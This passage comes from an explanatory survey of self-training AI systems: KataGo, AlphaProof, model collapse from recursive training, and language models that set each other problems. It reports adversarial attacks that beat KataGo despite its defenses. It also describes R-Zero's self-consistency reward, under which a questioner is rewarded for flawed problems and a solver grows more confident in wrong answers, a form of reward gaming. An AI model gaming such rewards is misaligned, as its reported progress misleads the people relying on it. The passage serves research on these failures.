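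Self-play can therefore miss weaknesses even with an exact referee. The rules correctly score every game the program plays, but two copies with the same blind spot rarely create a position that would expose it, and if they do, neither can exploit it. Some idealized forms of self-play converge in theory on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo learned to beat opponents that play as it does.

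*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. The first, which KataGo's developers had adopted in December 2022, was to start a small share of self-play games from positions that contained the trap. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. Each defense worked against the attacks KataGo had trained on, so the researchers trained new attackers against the finished programs.

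| Defense | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from known traps, version of December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones and loses a group | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from known traps, version of May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A long, thin ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |

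KataGo plays at a superhuman level when searching as few as 64 positions per move. The defenses made attacks harder when KataGo searched deeply, but it still did not learn the general idea. To a human, the new rings are minor variations on the old one and no harder to handle.

The third defense used a transformer, the design behind most language models, in place of the type of neural network that all the vulnerable programs shared. The ring trick also beat the new program. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because playing an opponent with identical strength and reasoning does little to encourage exploration. KataGo's public training run, which was still producing stronger networks in 2026, is due to switch to transformers, but on this evidence the switch alone is unlikely to remove the weakness.

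### AlphaProof

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, comes with a small program that checks every step, so mathematics can have a referee as exact as the rules of Go. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that adapts AlphaZero's method to Lean. The moves are tactics, short commands that transform what remains to be proved. A network proposes tactics and estimates how many steps are left, a search tries out sequences of tactics, and the network then trains on the proofs that Lean accepts.

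AlphaGo Zero started from nothing, but AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. AlphaProof also has no opponent. In Go, every game starts from the same empty board, and the difficulty comes from playing against a copy of the program. A prover needs a supply of problems, including some that are neither too easy nor too hard.

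DeepMind obtained the problems by having a language model translate about 1 million human-written ones into some 80 million Lean statements, with multiple versions of each problem. Even a wrong translation is useful, since AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove any statement and Lean can check either result.

In AlphaProof, a scheduling program took the place of Go's equally matched opponent. It favored new problems and those that AlphaProof had recently solved in some attempts but not others. It gave lower priority to problems that AlphaProof always or never solved, and it allowed a longer search after repeated failures on a problem. The network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs.

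AlphaProof also helped to train the language model that translated its problems into Lean. For some problems, DeepMind had correct Lean versions written by experts. The language model produced its own versions, and AlphaProof tried to prove them equivalent to the experts'. When it succeeded, the translation became training material for the language model. The collection of good examples grew from about 7,000 to 70,000, and the improved language model gave AlphaProof better problems. This fits Lipson's description of machines that create experience for each other, though the paper does not measure how much each improved the other.

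AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, and producing the problems took another 100,000. Throughout training, its success rate on problems outside its training set rose, and it came to need less search. The final version solved about 30 percent of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 simulations per problem, and earlier versions could not match that rate even with far more simulations. A stronger prover therefore produced more proofs from the same amount of computing, so the feedback exponent was probably above zero.

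But a limited supply of problems constrained AlphaProof's feedback, whereas AlphaGo Zero never ran out of opponents. By the end of training, AlphaProof had proved or disproved most of the 80 million statements, and it could learn little more from problems it could reliably solve.

For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof used a language model to write hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases and generalizations. A copy of AlphaProof trained on these variants before returning to the original problem. The table shows the share of problems solved on two tests, one of past IMO problems without geometry and one of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

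| Computing per problem | Method | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

From the top row to the bottom, computing rose 360,000-fold, but the share of unsolved problems fell by less than two fifths on either test. Some slowdown is expected because the remaining problems are the hardest. Training on variants solved problems that search alone had not, but the study did not test search alone with 50 or 500 TPU-days.

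At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the combined score to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

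In 2025, Hubert and colleagues still saw research mathematics, which often requires new concepts as well as proofs, as a considerable next step. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That verification doesn't show how Claude learned to find the proof. AlphaProof's results are evidence for learning from self-generated proofs because its developers measured the improvement during that training. The Riemann proof would be evidence for it only if Anthropic showed that the same kind of training was responsible.

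## Generations of models trained on earlier models' output

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof could learn from their own attempts because the rules of Go or the Lean checker showed whether each attempt succeeded. A language model can also train on text written by an earlier model, without any such check. If this is repeated over many generations, the models may lose quality and variety, which is called model collapse.

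### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest example uses the normal distribution, or bell curve. It has a center, called the mean, and a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the original data are n numbers drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1.

1. Compute the average of the n numbers and their average squared distance from that average. These two values define a fitted curve.
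2. Throw the numbers away and draw n new ones from the fitted curve.
3. Fit a curve to the new numbers, and repeat.

A set of numbers always lies a little closer to its own average than to the true mean. The average of n numbers misses the true mean by a squared distance of 1/n of the variance, in expectation, and the fitted variance is too small by the same amount. Each round therefore multiplies the expected variance by (1 − 1/n), and after k rounds it is

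(1 − 1/n)^k

When n is 100, the expected variance is 0.37 after 100 rounds and 0.00004 after 1,000. The rare values in the tails of the curve disappear first. At a variance of 1, about one number in 370 lies more than three units from the center. At 0.37, only about one in 1.4 million does, so a sample of 100 will almost never contain one, and later fits cannot recover values missing from the sample.

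Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n to correct this bias, which keeps the expected variance at 1 forever but does not prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proved that the variance in any single run still falls to zero. Suppose, for example, that the variance either rises by half or falls by half in each round, with equal chances. The average factor is 1, but a rise followed by a fall multiplies the variance by 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. After many rounds, the variance has shrunk in most runs, and a few runs with very large variance keep the average at 1.

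The collapse takes roughly n rounds, where n is the size of the training set, so it is slow for models with large training sets. Suresh and colleagues found a similar rule for words when each generation learns only how often words occur in the previous generation's text. The number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. By their formula, a word that occurred once has about a 16 percent chance of surviving ten rounds, while one that occurred a hundred times is almost certain to survive.

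Poor fitting and biased selection of samples can both make collapse much faster. In *ForTIFAI* (2025), random errors added to each estimate made the curve drift away from the original far sooner. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), increasing the sample from 100 to 500 considerably delayed the collapse when each generation used all its samples, but when each generation kept a biased selection, the variance fell quickly at every sample size.

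### The finding in language models

The best-known experiment is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024), by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next generation on the resulting artificial dataset, which was as large as the original.

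Training on real articles reduced the model's perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Later generations, trained only on generated text, lost 20 to 28 points of that gain. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original articles, the loss was minor.

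Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the tails of the distribution, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less. They trace both to three kinds of error that build up over generations. A finite sample misses rare cases, a model may be too simple to represent the data, and training may not find the best weights. Only the first kind occurs in the bell-curve example.

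Their models generated text by searching for likely continuations instead of sampling words at random. This search is a form of selection, and it probably made the collapse faster than random sampling would have.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In these experiments, each generation's output replaced most or all of the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this is unrealistic, because old text stays on the internet when new text appears. They trained small language models from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size, and the next model trained either on the new stories alone or on the new stories plus all the earlier ones. The table shows the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on real stories.

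| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, adding | Round 4, replacing | Round 10, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, favoring likely words | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Replacing the data raised GPT-2's perplexity from about 6 to 18 in ten rounds. The second row shows that selection can do a lot of damage when the original stories are gone, but does little damage when they remain.

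By round 4, the models in the adding condition had four times as much data as those in the replacing condition. To test whether this explained the difference in loss, the team also replaced the data with a synthetic dataset as large as the one in the adding condition. GPT-2's loss at round 4 was 2.18 with this dataset, so the amount of data explains part of the difference but not most of it.

The results were similar for a model that generates the shapes of molecules, but a model that generates faces did worse. It ended up producing a single face when each generation's output replaced the earlier training data. When the output was added to the earlier data instead, the model's error still rose, though much more slowly, and glasses and accessories disappeared from its faces.

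Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. Each round adds random noise to the labels. If new data replace the old, every round's noise adds equally to the squared error, so after n rounds the error is n times that of the first model. If data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the data, and its noise adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times that of the first model, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

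| Rounds | Replacing | Replacing with ever larger synthetic datasets | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

In *Collapse or Thrive* (2025), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that replacing earlier data and adding to it have different effects for language models, bell curves and a more flexible method of estimating distributions. They also tried a compromise in which all the data accumulate but each generation trains on a subset of fixed size, as a developer with a fixed computing budget might do. Performance then declined slowly.

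Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is. *Position* (2025) contrasts the view that any synthetic data critically degrades future models, unless its share shrinks to almost nothing, with the finding that errors probably stay bounded even as the share of real data falls toward zero. Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "model collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues count at least four definitions and use the term for errors that grow without limit. A model can avoid such errors and still be much worse than one trained on the same amount of real data.

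The final model can also be worse than the first. In the regression example, adding data leaves it with 64 percent more error. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that accumulating synthetic data gives a worse final model than using real data alone.

The language models trained on accumulated stories improved slightly, from a loss of 1.82 to 1.74, but they also trained for longer. In a smaller experiment with a fifth of the stories, four rounds of accumulation reduced the loss from 2.56 to 2.28. Training on only the real stories, with three passes instead of one, reduced it to 1.99. More training was enough to improve the models because they had not yet learned everything in the original stories.

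### What a closed loop cannot add

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a general argument for why a closed loop tends to decline. It uses these quantities:

- X is the truth about the task, such as which answers are correct.
- Z_t is the model after round t, meaning its weights.
- I(X; Z_t) is the mutual information between the two, the number of bits by which knowing the weights would reduce uncertainty about the task.

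In a closed loop, model Z_t produces synthetic data, and training on that data produces Z_{t+1}. Apart from random numbers, which are unrelated to the task, the data depend only on Z_t. Anything they reveal about X was therefore already in Z_t. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that no computation on data can increase the information the data hold about their source:

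I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t)

At best, the new model keeps all the information the old one had. In practice, finite samples and imperfect training usually lose some.

The bound changes if an outside signal S, such as a proof checker's verdicts, affects training:

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t)

The last term is the information that S provides about the task beyond what the model already contains. A verdict, like the result of a game, provides little information when the model could have predicted it, so a fixed set of tasks provides less and less as the model improves.

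The inequality also limits how fast information can grow. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so a loop with 10,000 verdicts per round can gain at most 10,000 bits per round, and its information about the task can grow at most linearly. The number of verdicts, or the detail in each, would have to grow exponentially for the information to do so over many rounds.

A signal must also stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether answers met a user's requirements, which it had to infer from the conversation, and then repeatedly retrained it on its own judgments. It accepted fewer of the same answers each time, until it rejected nearly all of them, although each round of criticism looked plausible on its own. A fixed judge would have been an outside signal, as is a fixed, stronger model that supplies training data.

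The inequality rules out learning new facts in a closed loop, but a model can still become better at using the information it already has. If the rules of Go count as part of Z, AlphaGo Zero had all the information about perfect play before its first game, and by the inequality it could not gain any more. Self-play still made it superhuman, by turning information that was impractical to use into good moves. Similarly, a language model that multiplies correctly in many small steps could train on its own results and learn to give the answer without the steps.

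The second inequality also gives only an upper bound, so it does not guarantee that a model with access to a good signal will learn from it.

### Repeated self-training of OLMo-2

Most collapse experiments used very small models. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested larger ones, the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2, an open family of language models. In each of three rounds, the model wrote 1 billion tokens of text and then trained on them. It wrote either without a prompt or from the first few tokens of a passage in its original training data. The table gives the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

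| Weights | Each text begins with | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Nothing | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7 billion | 64 real tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13 billion | Nothing | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion | 64 real tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

The declines are small, but the average fell in every round for both models, including when texts began with three real tokens. Even 64 real tokens didn't help, perhaps because they came from text the model had already learned from and so added little new information.

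The team also ranked the texts by how predictable they were to the 7-billion-weight model, then tried keeping only the most, middle or least predictable third. None of the three choices raised the average above its starting point. This fits the closed-loop argument, since the model's own estimate of predictability is not an outside signal.

To check whether the extra training itself was the problem, Nakamura and colleagues trained both models on 1 billion tokens of real text from a later stage of OLMo-2's development. The smaller model's score rose to 60.6, and the larger one's stayed at 65.3. In a separate comparison, another language model, GPT-4o, chose the original training data over the smaller model's unprompted texts 86 percent of the time in the first round and 98 percent in the third.

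Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the self-improvement other studies report probably comes from pipelines in which people have built in outside knowledge, for example through carefully designed prompts or filters.

### Some fresh data in every generation

Real training sets are likely to contain both new human text and text from earlier models. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, worked out what happens when developers cannot tell the two apart. Their model is a simple one that learns the probability of each next word. A share f of every generation's data is fresh, and the previous model wrote the rest. If generation t trains on n_t samples, its expected squared error R_t is

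R_t = (n₀/n_t)·R₀ + (1 − 1/n_t)·(1 − f)²·R_{t−1}

The first term is the error from the limited size of the new sample. The second is the error inherited from the previous model, and fresh data reduces it.

If every generation has the same large number of samples, the error settles at a level that depends on f, the fraction of fresh data. It is about 5.3 times the first model's error with 10 percent fresh data and about 1.3 times with 50 percent. No later model is better than the first, even if all its data are fresh, because each is trained on a new sample of the same size, without the earlier data.

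Continued improvement requires growing samples. If the share of fresh data stays constant, the error falls to zero for any sequence of sample sizes that grows without limit. That share can also shrink toward zero if it does so slowly enough, for example as 1/t while the number of samples grows as t². *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for repeatedly fitted bell curves.

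Training on purely synthetic data can also avoid total collapse if there is enough of it. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that when a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to its own samples, its variance stays above zero only if the sample size grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds. The model then preserves some variety but still learns nothing new.

These results are good news for anyone worried about pollution of the internet, but they offer little support for self-amplification. If f is 10 percent and each generation has twice as many samples as the last, the formula gives an error after ten generations of about a third of its original value. A developer who could identify all the real samples and train only on those would have about 200 times as many as at the start, and the error would fall to about 1/200 of its original value. The improvement therefore comes from the fresh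 data, and is slowed by the synthetic data. In the growth model, the feedback exponent g would be zero, because a better model does not increase the supply of fresh data.

An outside verifier that selects which model outputs to train on can add information without adding new human text. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* finds that verification by a human or a better model can prevent collapse and may lead the models to improve instead.

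### Gains that continue but saturate

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such a loop in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*. Instruction tuning means training a language model on examples of questions or requests with good answers. The team found that training on synthetic data could make a model's abilities more uneven. A version of Llama 3 became better at types of math problem it already handled well, and worse at some that it handled poorly, such as algebra and scheduling. Their method, KITE, is meant to counteract this.

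1. A statistical model from educational testing estimates which skills the language model lacks, based on the questions it gets right and wrong.
2. The language model writes new questions that target those skills. A change to the sampling makes it use less likely words more often.
3. The language model answers each question several times. KITE keeps questions on which its plausible answers moderately disagree, since these are probably neither too easy nor too hard.
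4. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, checks and corrects the answers.
5. The new examples join all the earlier ones, including the original human data, and the team trains a fresh copy of the base model on the whole set.

The table gives average scores on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge after five rounds. Self-Instruct is an older method in which the model writes new questions from a few examples, without looking for weaknesses.

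| Model | Before training | Human data only | Self-Instruct | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

KITE beat human data by 0.7 to 1.0 points on every model. Self-Instruct did worse than human data on every model, even though GPT-5 mini checked its answers too. An outside signal was therefore not enough, and the choice of questions determined how much the models could learn from it. Without the search for weaknesses, Llama-3-8B scored 43.2, slightly below its score before training.

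Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from GPT-5 mini's knowledge, which passes to the smaller model through the corrected answers, so this is not pure self-improvement. The human-data baseline had no such help in later rounds. A fairer test of the loop would give the baseline the same number of GPT-5 mini's answers to questions from another source.

The team ran Llama-3.2-3B for nine rounds. Its scores rose on all four tests in every round, but by less and less. The loop has feedback, since each model's failures shape the next round's questions, and it avoids collapse, but its gains do not compound. In a separate test on Wikipedia text, without the search for weaknesses, perplexity stayed roughly level over five generations, whereas with ordinary sampling it rose every time.

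### A threshold for learning from one another

In all these loops, adding machines or data could slow the decline or raise a plateau. *Spontaneous and Collective Learning in a Minimal Agent-Environment Model* (Ariosto, Garnier-Brun and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which sharing can turn decay into exponential growth, at least for a while. Of the results in this literature, it comes closest to a proven threshold for self-amplification.

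Their learners sort points from two overlapping clouds into two groups, without being told which cloud each point came from. Each learner starts with random weights, which define its dividing line. In each round, the learners receive a new batch of points. Each learner gets labels for these points from T other learners, its teachers, and adjusts its weights to reproduce those labels, with a penalty on large weights. When T is 1, the theory also describes a single learner that trains on its own guesses.

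The learners' alignment measures how well their dividing lines match the true direction between the clouds. It runs from 0 for a random line to 1 for a perfect one. Near zero, each round multiplies it by a constant. With a very strong penalty, that constant is

(1 + 1/σ²) / √(π/(2ρ) + 1/T)

Here σ is the spread of each cloud divided by the distance from its center to the midpoint between the clouds, and ρ is the number of points per round divided by the number of weights. Any slight initial alignment grows exponentially if the constant is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With σ at 1.5 and ρ at 1, the formula gives the following values.

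| Teachers | Alignment after one round, as a multiple of the last |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.07 |
| 16 | 1.13 |
| Unlimited | 1.15 |

The alignment shrinks by 10 percent a round with one teacher but grows by 7 percent a round with four, doubling about every ten rounds. As with averaged gradients, combining labels partly cancels the teachers' random mistakes and keeps whatever they have all learned about the clouds. The gain is more than a linear speed-up, because a single learner would never improve under these conditions.

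The growth then stops at a fixed point, where the new errors in each round balance the gains. Alignment cannot exceed 1, and noisy data can keep it well below that. Extra teachers soon add little, because the remaining benefit shrinks as 1/T.

Pooling labels can even be harmful. When the clouds are easy to tell apart, a single learner can often succeed with a weak penalty on large weights, but learners that pool labels need a stronger one. Their teachers barely agree at the start, and the conflicting labels can prevent learning.

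Ariosto and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to derive the threshold for very large numbers of points and weights, and it closely matched their simulations. The formula assumes that all the learners are equally aligned in the same direction. Learners that start at random may give the two groups opposite names, so they first have to reach a consensus, which takes longer in larger populations.

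The model is also consistent with the data processing inequality, because its loop is not closed. The learners never see a correct label, but the points come from the real clouds, and the learners gradually extract information from the points' positions. In further tests, learning also worked when the learners reused a limited set of points, provided each round offered enough variety.

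## Language models that set each other problems

In a more ambitious kind of loop, one language model writes problems, another solves them, and both learn from the results. This requires neither the human-written problems that AlphaProof practiced on nor the stronger model that corrected answers in KITE. Few systems fit Lipson's description of machines that create synthetic experiences for each other so literally. As in Go, the hope is that the challenge will keep growing as the learner improves.

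### How R-Zero works

The best-studied example is R-Zero, a 2025 method in which a questioner and a solver start as copies of the same language model. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one round as follows.

1. The questioner writes math problems, and the solver, which stays fixed for now, answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as the correct one.
2. The questioner receives a reward that depends on p, the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one. Training makes problems with high rewards more likely.
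3. The questioner then stays fixed and writes a large set of new problems. The system keeps those with a middling p, for example between 0.3 and 0.8.
4. The solver trains on these problems. Each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it does not.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, give the questioner's reward as

1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is 1 when half of the answers agree, 0.5 when three quarters agree and 0 when all of them do. As with evenly matched Go players, the aim is an uncertain result, but p measures only whether the solver agrees with itself, not whether it is right.

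Suppose the questioner generates a problem about a shirt that costs $80 after a 20 percent discount, and the solver must find the original price. The correct answer is $100, but a tempting mistake is to add 20 percent to $80, which gives $96. In ten attempts, the solver answers $96 five times, $100 four times and $64 once. Half of the answers agree, so the questioner receives the full reward. The solver receives a reward of 1 for each $96 and 0 for each $100, so training makes $96 more likely. If the solver later answers $96 eight times and $100 twice, its agreement has risen from 50 to 80 percent, which the loop records as progress, even though its accuracy has fallen from 40 to 20 percent.

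### A short rise and a long fall

Several teams have rerun R-Zero on the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and found early gains that did not last. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a ten-round run in which the average score on seven math tests rose from 46.2 percent before training to 49.1 percent in round three, then fell to 34.6 percent by round ten. Scores peaked in round one in *D2Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in round two in *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) and in round four of a 15-round run by Wang and colleagues. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for another method that trains a model on its own labels. Two models gained 3.2 and 5.3 points in the first three rounds, and further rounds added little or did harm.

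The problems themselves got worse. In the ten-round study, Li and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, examine 200 of R-Zero's problems from each of the first five rounds. The share of valid problems fell from 76.5 to 39.5 percent. The invalid problems had missing conditions, ambiguous definitions or contradictory assumptions.

R-Zero's reward helps explain why. A problem with a missing condition can divide the solver's answers just as a difficult problem does, so the questioner can earn a high reward for a flawed problem. The filter on p has the same weakness. Only 27.6 percent of the round-five problems that passed it were valid, a smaller share than before filtering.

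To measure the damage done by invalid problems, the team trained one copy of the starting model on 1,273 problems, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The first copy scored 46.5 percent and the second 49.9. Leaving two fifths of the problems invalid removed nearly all of the benefit of training.

The questioner also repeated itself. Three types of problem made up 59.5 percent of a sample from round five. R-Zero's penalty for repetition missed much of this because it groups problems by shared wording. Each problem's penalty is proportional to the size of its group. If a batch of 100 contains 22 problems of the same type, each should get a penalty of 0.22, but each gets only 0.01 if different wording puts them all in separate groups. In the sample from round five, R-Zero's method split the most common type of problem into 22 groups.

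Bad problems led to bad labels, and the solver that learned from those labels then supplied the labels for the next round, so the two models came to amplify each other's errors. By round ten, the majority answer was correct for only 2 percent of the valid problems.

### When a model can learn from its own judgment

Majority answers can still be useful at first. Suppose a problem has two plausible answers, and the solver gives the right one 60 percent of the time. The majority of nine independent attempts is then right 73 percent of the time. If the solver gives the right answer only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 27 percent of the time. Voting favors whichever answer the solver gives more often, so it raises accuracy on problems the solver usually gets right and lowers it on problems the solver usually gets wrong.

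Wang and colleagues cite Song and colleagues' 2024 explanation for the eventual decline, which is based on the generation–verification gap. The gap is the quality of the answers a model's own judgment selects minus the quality of its average answer. In the example, it is 13 points for the first problem and −13 points for the second. A model can learn from its own judgment only while the gap is positive. Learning also tends to close the gap, and once a solver gives the same answer every time, it can learn nothing from a vote among its answers.

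Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, prove a related result for an idealized loop. Under certain conditions, the accuracy of the solver's single answers approaches the starting accuracy of its majority votes. The guarantee does not extend to answers that the starting model could never have produced. The result sets no upper limit, so a real loop could do better, but the theory gives no reason to expect this.

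Experiments by Deng and colleagues also raise doubts about how much the questioner needs to learn. They kept the questioner fixed and had it write variations on its own problems. The system tended to keep a variation if it divided the solver's answers more evenly than the original problem did. After three rounds, the solvers did about as well as R-Zero's, and training took 52 to 61 percent less time. The choice of problems still depended on the solver, so some feedback remained. But over this short run, there was little sign that improving the questioner as well helped the solver.

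A closing gap can explain why the solver stops improving, but not why it ends up worse than it started. Wang and colleagues tracked this decline in their 15-round run of R-Zero by having the solver attempt each of 500 test problems eight times.

| Round | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
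| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

After round four, the solver's answers became less varied and its accuracy on a single attempt fell. By round 15, it could no longer solve many problems even in eight attempts. If it had only been settling on its best answers, it would have lost variety but become more accurate on a single attempt. Wrong labels and invalid problems are a likely cause of the decline.

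### Measuring what is new in each round

Wang and colleagues looked for a warning sign that would appear before accuracy fell. Their measure, learnable information gain, estimates how much each round adds to the previous one.

1. They train a small language model, with 160 million weights, on all the problems and answers from the previous round.
2. They measure how well this small model predicts the text of both rounds, using the average loss per token.
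3. The gain is the loss on the new round minus the loss on the previous one.

If the small model's loss is 1.0 on the previous round and 1.2 on the new one, the gain is 0.2. If the two losses are equal, the gain is zero. In the 15-round run, the gain reached zero in round three, one round before accuracy peaked. The team also ran five other self-training methods for 15 rounds. With all six methods, accuracy rose, levelled off and declined, and the gain fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before the peak.

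The measure concerns novelty and not truth or usefulness, so a round full of nonsense would score highly. A gain of zero also does not strictly mean that nothing is new. If the small model fits the previous round exactly, the gain is

difference between the two rounds + change in variety

where the first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, and the second is the change in entropy. A new round can therefore differ from the last and still have a gain of zero if its problems are less varied. R-Zero's growing repetition may have contributed to the early zero in this way.

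The team used the measure in ATRI, a method that gives more weight to unfamiliar examples and stops training once the gain has stayed low for two rounds. With neither feature, the average math score was 50.2 percent. Stopping early raised it to 52.5, and adding the weights raised it to 53.6. Most of the benefit therefore came from stopping training before it did damage, which preserves earlier gains but does not produce new ones. Adding problems from outside the loop then raised the score by another 2.1 points, as one would expect if the loop had run short of information.

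### Better problems and better judges

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li and colleagues propose R-Quest, a method that targets invalid and repeated problems. Before the loop begins, GPT-5.6-Sol labels a sample of R-Zero's problems as valid or invalid and answers the valid ones. The solver trains on these labels so that it can reject a flawed problem instead of guessing an answer. In each round, the solver then attempts each new problem nine times. If it rejects the problem in most of those attempts, the problem counts as invalid and the questioner loses reward.

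To check for repetition, a frozen copy of the starting model compares each new problem with eight others from the same batch. The questioner earns nothing for a problem if any of the eight is the same kind of task. A problem whose type makes up 10 percent of the batch has about a 43 percent chance of passing (0.9⁸). If its type makes up 30 percent, the chance falls to about 6 percent.

With these checks, the solver beat R-Zero's best score in all ten rounds. It reached 51.9 percent in round ten, 5.75 points above the starting model. From round four on, at least 94 percent of the problems were valid. Performance eventually collapsed when the team removed the validity check, but without the novelty check it declined only mildly and stayed above the starting level.

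R-Quest relied on an outside signal, the stronger model's labels, so it is not a closed loop. Examples with these labels made up a tenth of the solver's training material in every round, whereas R-Zero had no such examples. Training R-Zero on them too would show how much of R-Quest's stability comes from its checks. The solver's own labels were still poor, since its majority answer was correct for only 55 percent of the valid problems by round ten. That was far better than R-Zero's 2 percent, and evidently good enough to prevent a decline.

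R-Diverse reduces the questioner's reward for problems that resemble others in the same batch or any from earlier rounds. To measure resemblance, it translates each problem into a short program that would solve it, then compares the programs. A puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits and one about the wheels of different vehicles share few words but need nearly the same program. The solver also practices some old problems so that it does not forget how to solve them.

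On Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse raised the average math score from 42.6 to 52.6 percent over five rounds, improving it in every round. In the same study, R-Zero had fallen back to 42.9 percent by round five. R-Diverse's problems also got harder. The starting model could solve 47.5 percent of those from round one, but 39 percent of those from round five. Even so, R-Diverse was among the methods that eventually declined when Wang and colleagues ran them for 15 rounds.

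Chu and colleagues focused on how answers are judged. Their method, J-Zero, replaces majority votes with a reward model, a network that scores how good an answer is. This lets the models practice tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing a resignation letter. The questioner gets a higher reward when the solver scores badly. The reward model also trains in every round, on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. In half of the pairs, the solver's answer should be better than the questioner's answer to the same task. In the other half, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should be better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

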